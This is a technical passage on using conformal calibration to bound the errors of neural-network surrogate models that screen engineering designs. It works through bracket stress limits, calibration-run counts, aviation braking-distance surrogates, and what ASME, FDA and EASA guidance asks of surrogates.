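An engineer screening brackets against a 250 MPa stress limit should pass those predicted below 231 MPa without a solver run. Wrongly rejecting a good bracket costs less than passing a bad one, say $100 for a lost design, so she can reject a bracket without a solver run once the chance that it is good falls below 20%. That might happen just 4 MPa above the limit. The solver then handles predictions between 231 and 254 MPa, which make up 21% of her designs. A symmetric bound of ±19 MPa would send 31% to the solver.

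An engineer can compute a one-sided bound by ranking the signed errors (solver minus surrogate) instead of the absolute errors and taking the 198th smallest of 199 for α = 0.01. If errors are larger for some kinds of design, such as those near buckling, each kind needs its own ranking.

If the allowed failure rate α is set to c/w, where c is the cost of a solver run and w is the cost of a wrong verdict, a finite error bound needs at least w/c − 1 calibration runs, which together cost about w. With $20 runs and a $2,000 wrong verdict, that is 99 runs, or $1,980. If a weak bracket would instead lead to a $200,000 product recall, α is 0.0001 and the engineer needs 9,999 runs, about as many as it would take to solve all 10,000 designs she wants to screen. In that case she should use the surrogate only to find promising designs and run the solver on any she intends to build.

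### Several limits at once

The engineer can keep the total chance of accepting a wrong verdict within 5% by dividing α equally among her limits, as with stress and deflection earlier. Each additional limit widens the bounds. The table shows this effect for the stress limit, with her 199 runs and the same spread of predicted stresses as before.

| Number of limits | α for each | Rank of the score | Bound on stress | Deferred because of the stress limit |
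|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 190 | 12 MPa | 20% |
| 2 | 0.025 | 195 | 15 MPa | 25% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 198 | 25 MPa | 40% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 199 | 40 MPa | 60% |
| 11 | 0.0045 | none | infinite | 100% |

The other limits add deferrals of their own. With 11 limits, she has too few runs for any finite bound.

Splitting the failure rate unequally often works better. If nearly every bracket is far below its deflection limit, a wide bound on deflection causes few deferrals to the solver. The engineer can then give deflection an α of 0.005 and stress 0.045, which moves the stress bound only from the 190th calibration score, where it would be at α = 0.05, to the 191st. She has to fix the split before looking at the calibration errors.

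An engineer can also avoid splitting the failure rate among several limits by scoring each design on its largest scaled error across all of them, as for whole fields. Eleven limits then need no more solver runs than one. This gives much tighter bounds than an equal split only if the errors tend to occur together, as they may for stresses at neighbouring corners. With five independent, normally distributed errors, the two methods give bounds of almost the same width.

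### Many uses over a product's life

Small error rates also add up over repeated use. At an accepted-case error rate of 0.1%, 10,000 accepted designs include about ten bad ones. Keeping the chance of even one bad design among them below 1% would require an error rate of about one in a million.

The surrogate gives the same answer every time for the same input, so its errors are not independent across copies of the same design. If the engineer wrongly passes one bracket design and the factory makes 5,000 copies, all 5,000 are too weak. The cost w therefore has to cover every copy.

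### How many runs a rare failure needs

A conformal bound at α = 0.001 needs at least 999 calibration runs to be finite. With exactly 999, the bound is the largest error among them, and its true miss rate is above 0.1% for 37% of calibration sets, because the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. By the Clopper–Pearson bound, the engineer needs 2,995 accepted runs with no failure to be 95% confident that a fixed gate's error rate is below 0.1%. A target ten times lower requires about ten times as many runs.

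| Error rate to support | Runs needed, none failing | Time on one machine at an hour per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Even these runs may not be enough, because after a single failure they no longer support the claim. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, half the target in the first row, she has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure.

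The last three rows are the rates that European and US certification guidance sets for systems on large aeroplanes. Failures with major effects should be rarer than about 1 in 100,000 flight hours, hazardous ones rarer than 1 in 10 million, and catastrophic ones rarer than 1 in a billion. These rates are per flight hour, not per prediction, and a wrong prediction leads to an accident only if other safeguards fail too. If a gate accepts a bad part once in 10,000 cases and an independent physical test misses one bad part in 1,000, then a bad part gets through both in one case in 10 million. The calibration data can support only the gate's rate.

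Calibration could meet an existing requirement in nuclear regulation. After a large pipe break in a reactor, the metal cladding around the fuel must stay below about 1,200 °C. The US regulator accepts calculations that show this with 95% probability at 95% confidence. A common method is to run the simulation 59 times with randomly varied inputs and check that the highest temperature is below the limit. The engineer's 59 calibration cases for 95% coverage with 95% confidence come from the same calculation. A 5% failure rate is acceptable here because it applies only after the accident has happened, and such accidents are very unlikely.

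### A braking-distance surrogate with a safety margin

On board an aircraft, deferring a case to the solver may be impossible. Airbus wanted to predict braking distance during landing, but its approved reference model was too large and slow for the onboard computer. In *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020) treated a surrogate as safe if it overestimates the reference model's prediction with high probability, because overestimating braking distance is safer than underestimating it.

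*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) used 906,000 runs of the reference model: 544,000 for training, 181,000 for calibration and 181,000 for testing. Two ordinary networks were accurate but predicted too short a braking distance in 53% and 55% of test cases. Adding the largest under-estimate in the calibration set to every prediction reduced the rate of under-estimates on the test set to at most 1 in 100,000.

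The guaranteed rate is weaker than the measured one. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, at most 4 predictions in 10,000 are too short. This guarantee comes from a Bernstein inequality, which bounds the true error rate by the observed rate plus a small remainder. The team used a version that holds for every possible shift at once, so they could choose the shift after seeing the calibration errors. The rank argument gives a tighter bound from the same data. If the shift is the largest of n independent errors, the chance that its true failure rate is above p is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives p = 1.1 in 10,000 at the same confidence.

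The "one in a billion" is the chance that the calibration sample was misleading, not the rate of short predictions. Extra confidence takes few extra runs, because the number needed grows only logarithmically as that chance shrinks. Accepting a 5% chance instead would lower the bound on the rate of short predictions by a factor of only about seven.

The shift raised the mean squared error of the predictions from between 5 and 6 to between 94 and 142, so the typical error grew about fourfold or more. The value of 94 came from a network whose training loss included an estimate of the shift.

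In 50,000 landings, the guaranteed rate would allow 20 predictions that are too short, while the measured rate suggests at most one. Both figures assume that real landings resemble the calibration sample. Ducoffe notes that certification authorities require the sampled domain to extend beyond actual operations. If only 1% of the samples resembled an airline's actual landings, all the failures could be among them, and up to 4% of the airline's landings could get a prediction that is too short.

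*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) guarantees, without relying on statistics, that a network never underestimates an aircraft simulation. The simulation has six inputs, and its output never falls when an input rises. The method divides the input range into boxes and trains a network whose output also never falls when an input rises. At the lowest corner of each box, the network must be at least as high as the simulation is at the highest corner, so it is at or above the simulation everywhere in the box. Ducoffe lists a root-mean-square error of 446 for such a network, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary one.

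Where the reference is a finite table, developers can also store the entries that the network gets wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes this for a system that warns pilots of collisions. A program checks whether the current input is among the stored cases and uses the network only if it is not. In an earlier study, two networks agreed with the table in about 95% and 96% of cases, and the stored corrections took up 162 kB and 39 kB, compared with more than 100 MB for each network.

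Other aviation surrogates have no calibrated margin yet. US rules require an analysis of more than 10,000 simulated flights to certify a system that keeps fuel tanks from becoming flammable. In *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues trained an ensemble on 9,000 simulated flights and tested it on 3,000. It correctly classified 99.97% of flight minutes as flammable or not, but only about 0.7% of minutes were flammable, and it missed 1.4% of those. They found the ensemble occasionally overconfident and recommend calibrating its uncertainty before using it for certification.

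### What standards and regulators ask

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes the main engineering standards for checking simulation models. Its *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022) defines verification as establishing a model's mathematical correctness with respect to a reference model. By that definition, comparing a surrogate with its solver can verify the surrogate but not the solver.

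ASME's overview *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* lists separate subcommittees for medical devices, nuclear thermal fluids, airframe structures and machine learning. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, Kaizer proposes a way to judge learned models. He reviews reactor simulations at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and chairs ASME's machine learning subcommittee.

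The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) applies to models built on physics or other first principles and excludes standalone machine learning models. In a webinar on the guidance, Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, classed a network trained on the results of a first-principles model as a hybrid, for which only the first-principles components are in scope. A manufacturer therefore seems able to use the guidance to justify a solver, but not a surrogate trained on its results.

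The procedure in the guidance is still a useful template. The manufacturer states the question, the model's role in answering it, and the risk that a wrong result leads to harm. It then plans evidence in proportion to that risk, explains in advance why that evidence would be enough, and reassesses the case once the results are in. This review includes how close the predictions are to the safety threshold, the same distance that the limit rule uses. The FDA does not set a required level of credibility, so the manufacturer has to propose and defend its own ε and α.

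The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance and not yet regulation, applies all its general objectives to surrogates and adds two more. The applicant should record the accuracy of the reference model, and should identify and reduce the uncertainties that the surrogate adds, because the surrogate is "another step away from reality". If the surrogate completely replaces the reference model, its accuracy should match the reference model's credibility, or the applicant should compensate for the difference.

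EASA's general objectives describe something close to a gate. The system should indicate its confidence in each output. It should also monitor whether that confidence is high enough and whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance is guaranteed. The section on surrogates sets no numerical error rate and defines calibration only as producing calibrated probabilities. The objectives do not specify conformal prediction or any other method.

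These rules are still changing. EASA (2026) lists a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI and a new June 2026 draft of the concept paper. Under EASA's principle for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work, a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a company relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

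Under this principle, if the engineer screens 10,000 aircraft bracket designs with the surrogate and runs the solver on the one she builds, she has checked the stress she relies on. If she instead builds designs that the gate accepted without a solver run, the surrogate and its gate would need to be qualified as a tool, and her calibration set would be part of the evidence.
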